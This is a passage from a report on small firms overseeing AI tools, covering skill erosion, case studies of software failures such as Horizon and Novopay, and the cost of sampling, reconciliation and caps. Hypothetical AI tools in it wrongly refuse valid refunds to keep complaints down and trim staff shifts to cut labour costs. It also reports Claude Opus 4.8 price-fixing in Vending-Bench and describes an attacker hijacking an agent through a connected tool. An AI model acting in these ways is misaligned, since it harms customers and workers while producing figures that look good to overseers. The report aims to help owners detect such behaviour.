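Experience also affected when accountants overruled the tool. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the confidence score was low. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, says that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, say more cautiously that less experienced accountants "may"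 rely on low-confidence output or make too little use of the tool's suggestions. Accountants in general still tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions.

Suppose the shop's software files a $2,400 payment to a builder under repairs, with a low confidence score. An experienced bookkeeper would use the score to spot the entry, and would know enough accounting to ask what the builder did. Fixing a leak is an expense for this year, but building a storeroom creates an asset whose cost the shop normally spreads over many years.

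The score is useful only if the software's mistakes tend to get low scores. If it wrongly files the storeroom under repairs with a high score, an owner who checks only the flagged items will miss the mistake. So even here an owner needs a little technical knowledge, enough to realise that the score is the software's own estimate and can be wrong.

### When overruling the tool costs money

Overriding the tool can also make things worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at an auto-parts retailer whose merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the merchants knew things about the newer products that weren't yet in the data, but had little to add to the tool's long sales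 history for the older ones.

The shop's owner should therefore override a price mainly when they have information the tool lacks, such as news that roadworks will close the street next week. A vague feeling that the price is too high is a weaker reason, especially for a product with years of sales data.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner found a different problem in hotel pricing. Changing a price takes effort, so hotel managers don't always adjust it when they should. In the researchers' model, software that allows for this reluctance skews its recommendations to get managers to act, and the managers end up setting worse prices than they could. A manager may know what a room is worth in August without realising that the recommended $180 isn't the software's best estimate of the right price. The manager lacks technical knowledge that the vendor is the most likely to have.

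Profit is also the wrong measure for some overrides. An owner is right to pay twenty refunds that the AI wrongly refused, even though this costs the firm $600.

### How the ability to check fades

Domain knowledge protects a firm only while somebody there still has it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting company that had automated its clients' fixed-asset accounting, which covers things a business keeps for years, such as vans and machines. If a client buys a van for $30,000 and expects to use it for five years, the accountant might record a cost of $6,000 each year. After three years the van's book value is $12,000, so selling it for $14,000 produces a gain of $2,000. These rules aren't especially hard, but somebody has to remember them and know when they apply.

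The company later stopped using the software. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that the company's accountants could no longer do the work without it and that clients suffered serious problems. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the automation as seemingly effective and the decision to drop it as managerial. While the software was running, its output gave managers no reason to suspect that the staff had forgotten how to do the job.

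Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skills as a vicious circle. Relying on automation makes staff and the organisation complacent. People pay less attention to what the task involves, stop keeping up their skills and assess the output less carefully. Their skills then erode, which makes them more dependent on the software. Workers and their managers may not realise this is happening.

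According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. The manager may be right, since years of saved work could outweigh one bad period, but a single case can't settle that. The staff there were professional accountants, though, and the shop's owner probably has less skill to lose and fewer chances to practise it. The owner worked through the payroll 26 times a year before automation, but may only read a four-line recap afterwards.

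Similar losses may occur in other skilled work. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a study of doctors who began routinely using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. The same review describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average. A new bookkeeper who does good work with Claude may therefore be learning less than the work suggests. A small firm can also lose a skill all at once, if the only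 person who ever did the payroll by hand leaves.

### Which knowledge each part of oversight needs

Domain knowledge matters for every part of oversight, while the need for technical knowledge varies a great deal:

| Part of oversight | Knowledge of the work | Knowledge of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | Roughly what each figure should be | Very little |
| Noticing misaligned behaviour | What fair and honest conduct looks like | That a tool can hit a target by unwanted means |
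| Finding out why | Which step produced the wrong figure | Why the tool went wrong there |
| Stopping or correcting it | How to do the job another way | Where the controls are and what they cover |
| Repairing the harm | What the firm owes, and to whom | Which other records the same fault affected |

An owner without technical help can explain part of an error, for example by finding the step at which an employee's overtime disappeared. It is much harder to find out why Claude dropped the hours and whether it will do so again. The owner could guess that Claude ignores hours worked after midnight, but would need to test that guess before relying on it.

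Without a reliable explanation, the owner can still repair the harm by checking everything. At five minutes each, rechecking a year's 312 pay amounts would take 26 hours, which is unpleasant but possible. Rechecking 7,200 customer replies at two minutes each would take 240 hours, or six working weeks. If the owner knew the cause, they could check only the replies it might have affected. The lack of technical knowledge therefore creates far more work for the shop in customer service than in payroll.

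Stopping a tool takes little technical knowledge, but the firm then needs another way to do the work. Penttinen warns in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people who remain accountable for a task they no longer understand can't respond when the automation fails. If nobody in a shop can still run the payroll without Claude, an owner who pauses it the day before payday can't pay the staff on time.

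To notice misaligned behaviour, an owner needs to know one technical fact: a tool can meet its target in ways the firm doesn't want. A non-specialist can learn this quickly. For example, an owner who knows that a tool can reduce open complaints by rejecting valid claims has a reason to read some of the refusals when complaints fall. The owner doesn't need to know how the model works, but does need to remember what a valid claim looks like.

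Some of the most useful knowledge is knowing who can help with which problem, which Cohen and Levinthal include in absorptive capacity. This is much easier for an owner to learn than how language models work. For example, the owner can find out before anything goes wrong who can read the tool's activity log and how quickly they answer.

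## What happened when earlier software failed in small organisations?

In most of the best-known cases, the people using the software noticed within weeks, and sometimes within an hour, that something was wrong. They seldom found out why, and they usually depended on the supplier or another large organisation to fix it. The five cases here range from an hour-long failure on Amazon to a scandal lasting more than twenty years. For each, we ask who noticed, how soon, whether they could find and correct the cause, and who paid.

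All five cases became public because somebody noticed a fault and complained. Faults that nobody noticed can't appear on such a list, so the cases are better evidence of what happens after people notice a fault than of how often they notice one.

### How Horizon turned a defect into a debt

Britain's state-owned Post Office has more than 11,000 branches. Subpostmasters run many of them as independent businesses, often from a counter inside a shop. Around 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system that recorded every sale and produced each branch's accounts. Subpostmasters had to use it. The computer company ICL designed the system, and Fujitsu, which took over ICL, ran it.

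At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with its own records. For cash, the sum was roughly

shortfall = (opening cash + recorded receipts − recorded payments) − cash counted.

A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money or given the wrong change, or that one of the recorded figures was wrong.

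The Dalmellington bug, named after the branch where it came to light, shows how that could happen. It affected subpostmasters who also ran a part-time "outreach" service, such as a mobile van or a village hall counter, and sent cash to it. An automatic log-out could fail to close an earlier process, which left the delivery screen open after the subpostmaster had recorded the cash (High Court, 2019, technical appendix). Each further press of Enter recorded the same delivery again. In October 2015 the Dalmellington subpostmaster tried to transfer £8,000, pressed Enter three more times and transferred £32,000 instead.

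Suppose the outreach counter started with £5,000, received the £8,000 and took a net £1,000 from customers. It would have £14,000 in the till, but Horizon's records would add up to £38,000, so the accounts would show £24,000 missing.

Fujitsu later found 112 possible occurrences of the bug since 2010. None of the 96 before 2015 had led to a call to its specialist support team. The Post Office's barrister pointed out in court that an outsider could not tell the bug from a subpostmaster entering a delivery twice by accident. The Post Office or the subpostmasters corrected 108 of the 112 at the time, so this bug probably ruined nobody. But neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu recognised the common cause, and the bug remained in the software for five years.

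Another bug shows even more clearly that a fault can recur when people repair the harm without asking why it occurred. Horizon failed to delete some old records from late 2010, and a year later it added them to the branches' current accounts. One branch appeared to lose £9,799.88, while another gained £3,100. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote the sums off but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The error recurred the following year, but this time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and Fujitsu found the cause in three days.

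Fujitsu already knew about some other defects. One, which nobody had told the subpostmasters about, could corrupt transfers of cash within a branch. A Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006 that it "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

### What a subpostmaster could see

Many of the subpostmasters who later sued noticed a problem as soon as they counted the cash, and they knew their work well. One of them, Mrs Stubbs, had 27 years' experience in her branch. Alan Bates had worked with IT before, and when he asked for more training, the Post Office told him he wasn't entitled to any. Mr Latif, whom the Post Office trusted to train other subpostmasters, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and saw it disappear from the accounts.

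They could not get much further because most of the evidence was out of their reach. In the main ruling on the software, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser set out who had access to what:

| | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch transaction log | For 42 days, later 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Records in central systems | No | Yes | Yes |
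| Record of keys pressed in the branch | No | By request to Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges | Yes |
| Power to insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge | – | Only from inside the branch | Yes, remotely |

Subpostmasters could print the transaction log, but only on a till roll. A Post Office witness used the size of a large courtroom to show how long the roll would be for one day at a busy branch. The Post Office had far more data, yet it too relied on Fujitsu to say whether a defect had caused a shortfall.

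Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, and a transaction they inserted could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu kept no logs of the users with the most system access before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs showed when those users logged on and off but not what they did.

Subpostmasters also could not see each other's accounts. In 2010, a bug affecting about 60 branches made discrepancies disappear from the branch's screen while they remained in the central records. An affected subpostmaster who asked ten randomly chosen colleagues would have had about a 5% chance of finding another victim. The claimants said the Post Office had worsened this isolation by telling them that nobody else was having such problems.

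### Why the burden fell on subpostmasters

A subpostmaster who wanted to open for the next trading period had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures. If the figures showed a shortfall under £150, the subpostmaster had to put the money in the till. If it was larger, they could pay immediately or "settle centrally", which effectively meant asking for time to pay. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure, and Fujitsu's chief architect for the system told the court that this was deliberate. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but Horizon did not record the dispute.

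The Post Office then argued that a completed statement was an account the subpostmaster had agreed to. It also claimed it was entitled to infer from Horizon's figures that a shortfall was real and that the subpostmaster was responsible. According to Fraser (2019) in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, the Post Office's position was that anyone who disagreed had to prove the shortfall was not their fault. To do that, they would have needed records that only the Post Office or Fujitsu could obtain.

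Criminal courts in England and Wales similarly presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, maintained that Horizon was reliable. A defendant with one branch's figures and a few weeks of till rolls had little evidence to the contrary.

The subpostmasters' position improved only when about 550 claimants, nearly all of them subpostmasters, sued together. In March 2019 the judge, Fraser, ruled largely in their favour on the contracts. According to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, he held that the two sides owed each other a duty of good faith, which included transparency and cooperation, and he struck out several unfair terms. The Post Office's *Initial Summary of the Common Issues Judgment* states that the Post Office could no longer recover money by showing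 a shortfall alone. It would have to prove that the shortfall was connected to a real loss.

### What the Horizon Issues judgment found

In December 2019 Fraser answered 15 technical questions about Horizon. He found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times, and that from 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon had caused any given unexplained shortfall. He called the first version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust" and found the second slightly better. The experts on both sides agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was much better still.

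Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to its bugs, and subpostmasters could not trace the causes of shortfalls in their branch accounts without the Post Office's cooperation. The experts' table listed 29 suspected bugs. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) gives the years for each, and a few lasted almost a decade. Some of the 29 could not have affected branch accounts, but even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 had caused lasting discrepancies.

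The Post Office's barrister had suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a Horizon bug cause a loss in their branch. Fraser rejected this and called the Post Office's repeated denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

The judgment does not establish how much of the missing money was due to bugs, because Fujitsu's records were too poor. Fujitsu also handed over about 5,000 entries from its log of known errors only after the trial had ended. The Post Office sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year, and 23% of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander were wrong.

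Subpostmasters were the first to suffer, and some lost their savings or were imprisoned. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, which summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's final report. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) notes that some people died before they received any compensation.

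Taxpayers are now paying the compensation. The Post Office's response to that volume, *We apologise unreservedly*, put the total at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of about £130,000 each. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes a slow and adversarial claims process and blames the Post Office's own approach more than its lawyers. The rest of the inquiry's report could not be published before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police were waiting for it before recommending criminal charges.

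### School pay in New Zealand

In August 2012 New Zealand's Ministry of Education moved its schools to a new payroll service called Novopay, and thousands of errors followed. RNZ's *Inquiry faults Education Ministry over Novopay* (2013) reported that some teaching staff were underpaid, some were overpaid and some were not paid at all. Staff who were not paid knew about the error on payday.

School administrators could recognise a wrong wage but could not repair Novopay, the payroll system that produced it. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Novopay's effect on school audits* reports that the payroll service centre was not fully ready when Novopay started and that the ministry had not trained school staff adequately. The official inquiry, quoted in Kiwiblog's *The Novopay inquiry* (2013), found that principals, administrators and school trustees were barely involved in defining what the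 system had to do, and that new requirements were still emerging after it went live. The people who knew the most about school pay therefore had few chances to point out a missing pay rule before it affected somebody's wages.

Some of the errors were much harder to notice. Part of a school's wage bill comes from the ministry and part from the school's own board, and a wrong funding code charges the wrong one. The teacher still gets the right pay and has no reason to complain, so somebody has to check the school's budget to find the mistake. The Office of the Auditor-General (2021) tracked these errors along with others and found that they decreased between 2012 and 2020.

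The government responded very differently from the Post Office. Within ten months an inquiry had blamed the Ministry of Education, which accepted the findings and admitted it had lacked the skills, processes and governance for the project (Ministry of Education, 2013). Taxpayers paid the extra cost of making Novopay work, but staff had already gone without pay and schools had spent time chasing the missing money.

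### A penny on Amazon

RepricerExpress, a tool from a company in Northern Ireland, changed small sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. Between 7pm and 8pm on Friday 12 December 2014, it cut many of those prices to a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes the fault as a self-reinforcing loop. For example, if two sellers' tools each price 10% below the other, a £20 toy will cost a penny after about 72 cuts. A minimum price that the tool could not override would stop the price from falling further.

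Shoppers noticed the penny prices quickly and had good reason to keep buying. Sellers noticed when the orders came in, if they were watching. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that one company was holding its Christmas party at the time. The estimate that 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items were affected came from a competitor of RepricerExpress, so it may be too high.

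The vendor had a fix in place by 8pm, according to ChannelX (2014), but some sellers had already received hundreds of orders. Only Amazon could cancel many of these in time. London Loves Business' *Nightmare before Christmas for Amazon sellers* reported Amazon's statement that it had cancelled the vast majority at no cost to the sellers. But the video-game retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy-dress company, told The Guardian that she was still getting penny orders after asking Amazon to cancel them, and that she feared bankruptcy.

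The vendor had advertised the tool as "risk free and safe in every way". Its chief executive apologised. Sellers who had cancelled orders got angry reviews from those customers, and EcommerceBytes reported that some sellers lost their prominent position on Amazon's product pages because of the bad feedback.

### Advertising budgets that vanished by lunchtime

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells an automated advertising tool called Advantage+. The advertiser sets a budget, and the tool decides who sees the ads and what to pay for each view. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the tool repeatedly overspent for several weeks from 14 February 2024. Bourne (2024) reported in *Meta faces backlash as automated ad system drains budgets with little payoff* that some customers said it had used up a whole day's budget within hours and raised their costs as much as tenfold.

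Suppose a shop budgets $100 a day for ads and normally pays $10 per thousand views, which gets it 10,000 views. At ten times the price it gets 1,000, but if the tool stays within the budget, the spending figure looks the same as on any other day. The owner would have to check the price per view or notice that orders had stopped.

Advertisers who noticed often could not tell whether the fault was Meta's or their own, since an ad can fail because it is bad. They compared notes on Reddit, under headings such as "Is it just me?", and found others with the same problem. This was quick and free, whereas subpostmasters had taken years to find one another, but it could not show advertisers where their money had gone. AdExchanger's opinion piece *There's a lot wrong with Google and Meta's non-transparent refund practices* argues that advertisers can't prove a tool misspent their budget when they don't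 know where the ads ran or how Meta arrived at the price. Although this is one writer's opinion, it identifies a real difficulty with asking for a refund.

An owner could pause the ads, but Meta, which had received the money, decided whether to refund it. When Meta apologised for one overspend, Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by 'thousands'* said advertisers had to apply for refunds and might not get them. After what seems to have been an earlier fault, Meta rejected a refund request from a merchant who sold homemade clothes, according to AdExchanger's *How Meta has or hasn't responded to a major account overspend error*.

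### A city chatbot that gave illegal advice

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It used Microsoft's AI service, which makes it the closest of the five cases to the tools small firms use now. It told owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. According to Wilkins, the chatbot made this error when analysing the information it had just presented. It also said a shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020.

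Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY exposed the problem in late March 2024, more than five months after the launch. An owner who needed to ask about tips was unlikely to know that the answer was wrong, and the owner's accounts would not have shown the error. The workers might have complained if they knew the law.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some of the chatbot's answers were wrong but kept it running, according to the Associated Press article *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning, reproduced in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), telling users to double-check every answer using the links provided. The advice was reasonable, but it left the checking to people who had come for help because they did not know the rules.

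The city later improved some answers and apparently restricted the questions the chatbot would take. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught* (2026) reported that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first stories. It is unknown how many owners had followed its advice.

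### The five cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed, and when | Could users find the cause? | Could users correct it? | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Subpostmasters, often at the next cash count | Rarely | Usually only with the Post Office's help | Subpostmasters, then taxpayers |
| Novopay | School staff, on payday | No | Only through the payroll service | Staff and schools at first, then taxpayers |
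| RepricerExpress | Shoppers and some sellers, within the hour | No, but the vendor could | Partly, and Amazon cancelled most orders | Sellers whose goods had shipped |
| Meta's Advantage+ | Advertisers, within hours or days | No | They could pause ads but not recover the money | Advertisers, unless Meta gave a refund |
| New York's chatbot | Journalists, after five months | No | They could ignore it but not fix it | The city, and anyone who acted on the advice |

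How long the trouble lasted depended mostly on how the organisation that could find the cause responded, not on how soon people noticed. Subpostmasters and Amazon sellers both noticed fairly quickly, but the sellers' problem was fixed in an hour, while the subpostmasters' took a High Court trial. RepricerExpress had angry customers who could leave, and it could not blame them for selling a mattress for a penny, whereas the Post Office could collect the missing money from the subpostmaster who reported it.

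Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have the power to intervene (causal power), access to the relevant information (epistemic access) and the intention to reduce the risk. The small firm wanted the problem solved, but the supplier had the records and the means to solve it.

### What carries over to AI tools

AI divides the firm from its supplier in almost the same way earlier software did. When an AI tool runs on the vendor's servers, the owner depends on whatever logs the vendor keeps and chooses to show. Owners also still can't see whether other customers have the same problem. If a payroll tool drops two hours of overtime, an owner can't tell from one shop's timesheets whether the cause was an odd spreadsheet or a fault affecting thousands of customers.

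Small firms usually have more power over their AI supplier than subpostmasters had over the Post Office, which imposed Horizon on them, held them liable for its figures and prosecuted some of them. A shop's owner can cancel a subscription to Claude, and Anthropic doesn't bill the owner for any shortfall in Claude's figures. The risk is greater when the AI belongs to a company the firm can't easily leave, such as the marketplace where it makes most of its sales.

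The cause of an AI's mistake may be harder to find than the cause of a Horizon error, even with a willing vendor. Horizon was conventional software, so the same sequence of steps could trigger the same bug again. Once Fujitsu understood the Dalmellington bug, it could search five years of data for deliveries with duplicate numbers, count the likely cases and write one fix for every branch. A language model may read a timesheet correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so the vendor may be unable to reproduce the mistake. There may also be nothing like a duplicate number to search for.

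An owner can ask an AI tool for its reasons, which subpostmasters could not do with Horizon. But the model writes its explanation after the event, so the explanation needs checking and may not give the actual cause. An AI tool could also take only minutes to search very long transaction records for a repeated delivery, if the owner can get the records.

How quickly people noticed these failures is the least safe thing to generalise from. Missing cash, unpaid wages, penny sales and empty advertising budgets all hurt someone who could complain. But a reply tool that wrongly refuses refunds makes the shop's figures look better, and an owner has little reason to question an answer about tips that suits them. New York's chatbot was the only one of the five built on a modern language model, and the only one whose faults were discovered because outsiders went looking for them.

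## Which checks can an owner do, and what would they catch?

The owner of a shop like the one in this report's example could run a useful set of checks in under an hour a week. These checks would catch many of the most expensive financial errors but much less misaligned behaviour, because most involve looking for bad figures and misaligned behaviour often produces good ones. Reading the tool's output, the most obvious check, is worthwhile for payslips but not for most customer messages.

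### How much a sample reveals

If a tool gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, and the errors are independent, a random sample of *n* outputs has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing at least one error. If the shop's reply tool gets 1% of its messages wrong, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of containing a bad one. A sample of 300, half of the month's messages, has a 95% chance.

The owner also has to recognise the error. If the sample contains a single error, the chance of catching it is the hit rate, *h*. If it contains several, the owner has several chances, so the overall chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p* × *h*)^*n*. The table assumes a hit rate of 40%, the middle of the range that experiments on reviewers suggest:

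| Messages read | Chance the sample contains an error | Chance the owner catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% |
| 300 | 95% | 70% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 91% |

An owner who reads all 600 will probably learn that the tool makes mistakes, but will still catch only two or three of the six it makes that month.

A sample with no visible errors is weak evidence that the tool works well. If the tool got one reply in ten wrong, this owner would still find nothing wrong in a sample of 30 replies about 29% of the time.

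An owner can catch many more errors by choosing which messages to read. Suppose 60 customers a month ask for a refund and 40 of them deserve one, but the tool has started refusing half of the valid claims to keep complaints down. It now sends 40 refusals a month, 20 of them wrong. If the owner spends ten minutes reading ten messages picked at random from all 600 messages, the chance of catching a wrongful refusal is about 13%. If the owner spends the same ten minutes reading ten refusals, the chance is about 89%.

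The owner should find the refusals by searching the sent messages or comparing refund requests with payments, because the tool's list could leave out refusals it has labelled as something else.

### Errors that repeat every payday

The owner knows the staff and their usual wages, so we assume a 60% chance of spotting an error in a payslip they check. If one of the 12 payslips is wrong and the owner checks three at random, the chance of catching the error is a quarter of 60%, or 15%. Checking all 12 raises it to 60%.

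An error that recurs every payday gives the owner more chances, unless the wrong amount has come to look normal. The table compares two extremes. In one, the owner looks at each payslip afresh every time, while in the other, an error that the owner misses at first sight is never caught:

| | Fresh look every time | Only the first look counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 checked, one payday | 15% | 15% |
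| 3 of 12 checked, six paydays | 62% | 49% |
| 3 of 12 checked, a year | 98% | 60% |
| All 12 checked, one payday | 60% | 60% |
| All 12 checked, six paydays | 99.6% | 60% |

An owner who misses a payslip error the first time can probably still catch it later, but is less likely to than someone seeing it fresh. If only the first look counted, checking every payslip would find the error sooner but would be no more likely to find it in the end. The owner can get closer to a fresh look by comparing each payslip with the timesheet and the agreed hourly rate instead of the previous payslip. Having someone else do the check every few months would also help, because that person has not already accepted the wrong amount.

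### When reading is worth the time

A check pays for itself if

*p* × *h* × loss avoided > cost of the check.

The inputs below are assumptions, and an owner should replace them with figures from the business:

| | Payslip | Customer message |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost, with the owner's time at $30 an hour | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
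| Loss avoided by catching an error | $200 | $20 |
| Expected saving per check | $2.40 | $0.12 |

Over a year, checking all 312 payslips would cost $468 of the owner's time and save about $750. Reading all 7,200 messages would cost $3,600 and save about $860. The payslip result is not very secure, because the check would cost more than it saved if the hit rate fell below 37.5% or the error rate fell below 1.25%.

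At a 1% error rate, reading a message is worthwhile only if a mistake in it would cost more than about $83. A mistake in a quote for a large order might cost that much, but one in a reply about opening hours wouldn't.

One weakness of the rule is that it depends on whose losses the owner counts. An owner who counts only the shop's money would never check a refusal, since a wrongful one saves the shop $30. If the owner counts the customer's $30 as a loss, reading refusals is worthwhile even if only 5% are wrong and the owner catches only 40% of those. Each reading would save an expected $0.60 and take $0.50 of the owner's time.

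It also treats each error as separate. But one wrongful refusal may lead the owner to a pattern, and stopping the pattern prevents all the later ones. Reading ten refusals a month costs $5 and has an 89% chance of exposing a fault that costs customers $600 a month. Reading a few messages regularly therefore makes sense even when reading all of them would waste time.

### Comparing totals

Some checks don't require reading individual items. The simplest is to reconcile the books with the bank. The owner takes the closing balance from the bank's own website, adjusts it for payments that haven't cleared, and compares it with the balance in the books. If the books show $14,200 and the bank shows $14,140 with nothing outstanding, somebody has to explain the $60 difference. The tool might have sent each of two $30 refunds twice but recorded each only once.

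Claude's month-end workflow already does much of this, but if the tool also keeps the books, it is checking its own work. An owner can look up the bank balance in a minute without relying on the tool.

Reconciling the books with the bank statement catches missing entries, duplicates and wrong amounts. It does not catch a payment in the wrong category, an unrecorded, unpaid bill or an overpaid wage, because the bank statement and the books still match. It also misses most misaligned behaviour. For example, a refund that the tool wrongly refused appears in neither record, and unbilled goods show up only when the owner compares deliveries with invoices.

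For payroll, the most useful total to check is hours. Suppose the time clock shows that the 12 employees worked 840 hours in a pay period, but the tool sends 832 to the payroll service. Comparing the two totals shows the owner that eight hours are missing. If those hours were overtime at $30 an hour, the pay total would be only $240 too low, or 1.4% of a payroll of about $17,000. An owner who compared it with the last payday could easily assume that employees had worked slightly less.

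Checking the total hours won't catch a wrong hourly rate, or two hours credited to the wrong employee. Dividing each person's pay before tax by their hours would expose most wrong rates, but overtime complicates the comparison. Errors of a few dollars will often go unnoticed.

This check can reveal some misaligned behaviour if the owner uses the original clock records. For example, an owner might ask the tool to keep labour costs down, and it might start trimming ten minutes from every shift as "rounding". If the 12 employees each worked nine shifts per pay period, they would lose a total of 18 hours' pay every payday. The payroll would match the timesheets the tool had tidied, but not the original clock records.

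### Limits on prices, spending and access

A price floor stops a tool from selling below a chosen price, as long as the owner sets it where the tool can't override it. If a product costs the shop $6 and the marketplace takes 15%, the shop loses money on any sale below $7.06 ($6 ÷ 0.85), so the owner can set the floor there. For 400 products, the owner can calculate the floors in a spreadsheet from a column of costs, but has to update them when suppliers raise their prices.

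Price floors and ceilings don't catch bad prices between them. If the best price is $12 and the floor is below $8, the tool can charge $8 all year without being flagged. The limits reveal misaligned behaviour only when it pushes a price outside them. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its price by 34% after price-fixing. A ceiling 25% above the usual price would have flagged that increase, but not an agreement to charge 10% more.

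A spending cap limits the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. The most the firm can lose is roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody looks. With a cap of $300 a day on refunds, a fault that runs from Friday to Sunday costs at most $900. The cap should be enforced outside the tool, because some advertisers found that Meta's software overspent the budgets they had set in it. For example, the firm could pay refunds from a separate account that holds only a few hundred dollars and has no overdraft.

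Limiting access works the same way, since a tool without permission to submit payroll can't submit an incorrect one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from four other countries, gives a hypothetical example of what can happen when access isn't limited. An organisation lets an AI purchasing agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

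Caps catch a tool that pays out too much but not one that pays out too little, so an owner who wants to detect misaligned behaviour also needs alerts for suspiciously good figures. In the refund example, the monthly number of refunds falls from 40 to 20. If refunds vary randomly around 40, a count of 20 or fewer would occur by chance in less than one month in a thousand, so the owner should investigate. But if the tool wrongly refused only five valid claims, the count would fall to 35, and a count that low or lower would occur by chance in about a quarter of months.

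### Delays and second approvers

A delay gives people time to stop an action they can't undo. A ledger entry is easy to correct, but a refund or a sent email often can't be taken back. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, and requiring human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. It adds that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

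The shop could hold large refunds until the next morning and prepare payroll two days before the deadline. A delay helps only if something prompts a person to check before it ends. If RepricerExpress had held every large price cut for two hours without telling anyone, sellers would have had no penny orders to alert them during that time, and the bad prices might have appeared two hours later. An alert such as "214 prices are about to fall by more than half" would have been much more useful.

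An owner can delay the tool's decisions so that someone can check them first, but that person will miss any error that looks normal to them. They will catch misaligned behaviour only if they can see what the tool is about to do and would object to it. Delays also make the tool less useful, because a customer who writes at 9pm may have to wait until morning for a decision.

If two approvers each caught 60% of errors, together they would probably catch less than the 84% expected if their misses were independent. The pairs of students in Skitka's experiment did no better than students working alone. Two people who look at the same four-line recap will tend to miss the same things.

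Even if the two checks are fully independent, the second is worth less than the first because it can catch only the 40% of errors that the first missed. Its expected saving on a payslip is 2% × 40% × 60% × $200, or $0.96, which is less than its $1.50 cost. But on a $5,000 payment to a new supplier, it would save $6 on average even if only one such payment in 200 was wrong.

A second approver is most useful when they know something the first doesn't. For example, a shift manager knows who stayed late on Saturday, and the person at the counter knows which customers came back angry. Someone close to the people affected is also more likely to recognise misaligned behaviour by the AI. An owner who works alone has nobody else in the firm to act as second approver.

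### Complaints as a check

Complaints are free and can reveal problems that don't show up in totals. Research on employee fraud gives some idea of their value. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases that its members investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, while account reconciliation uncovered 5%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

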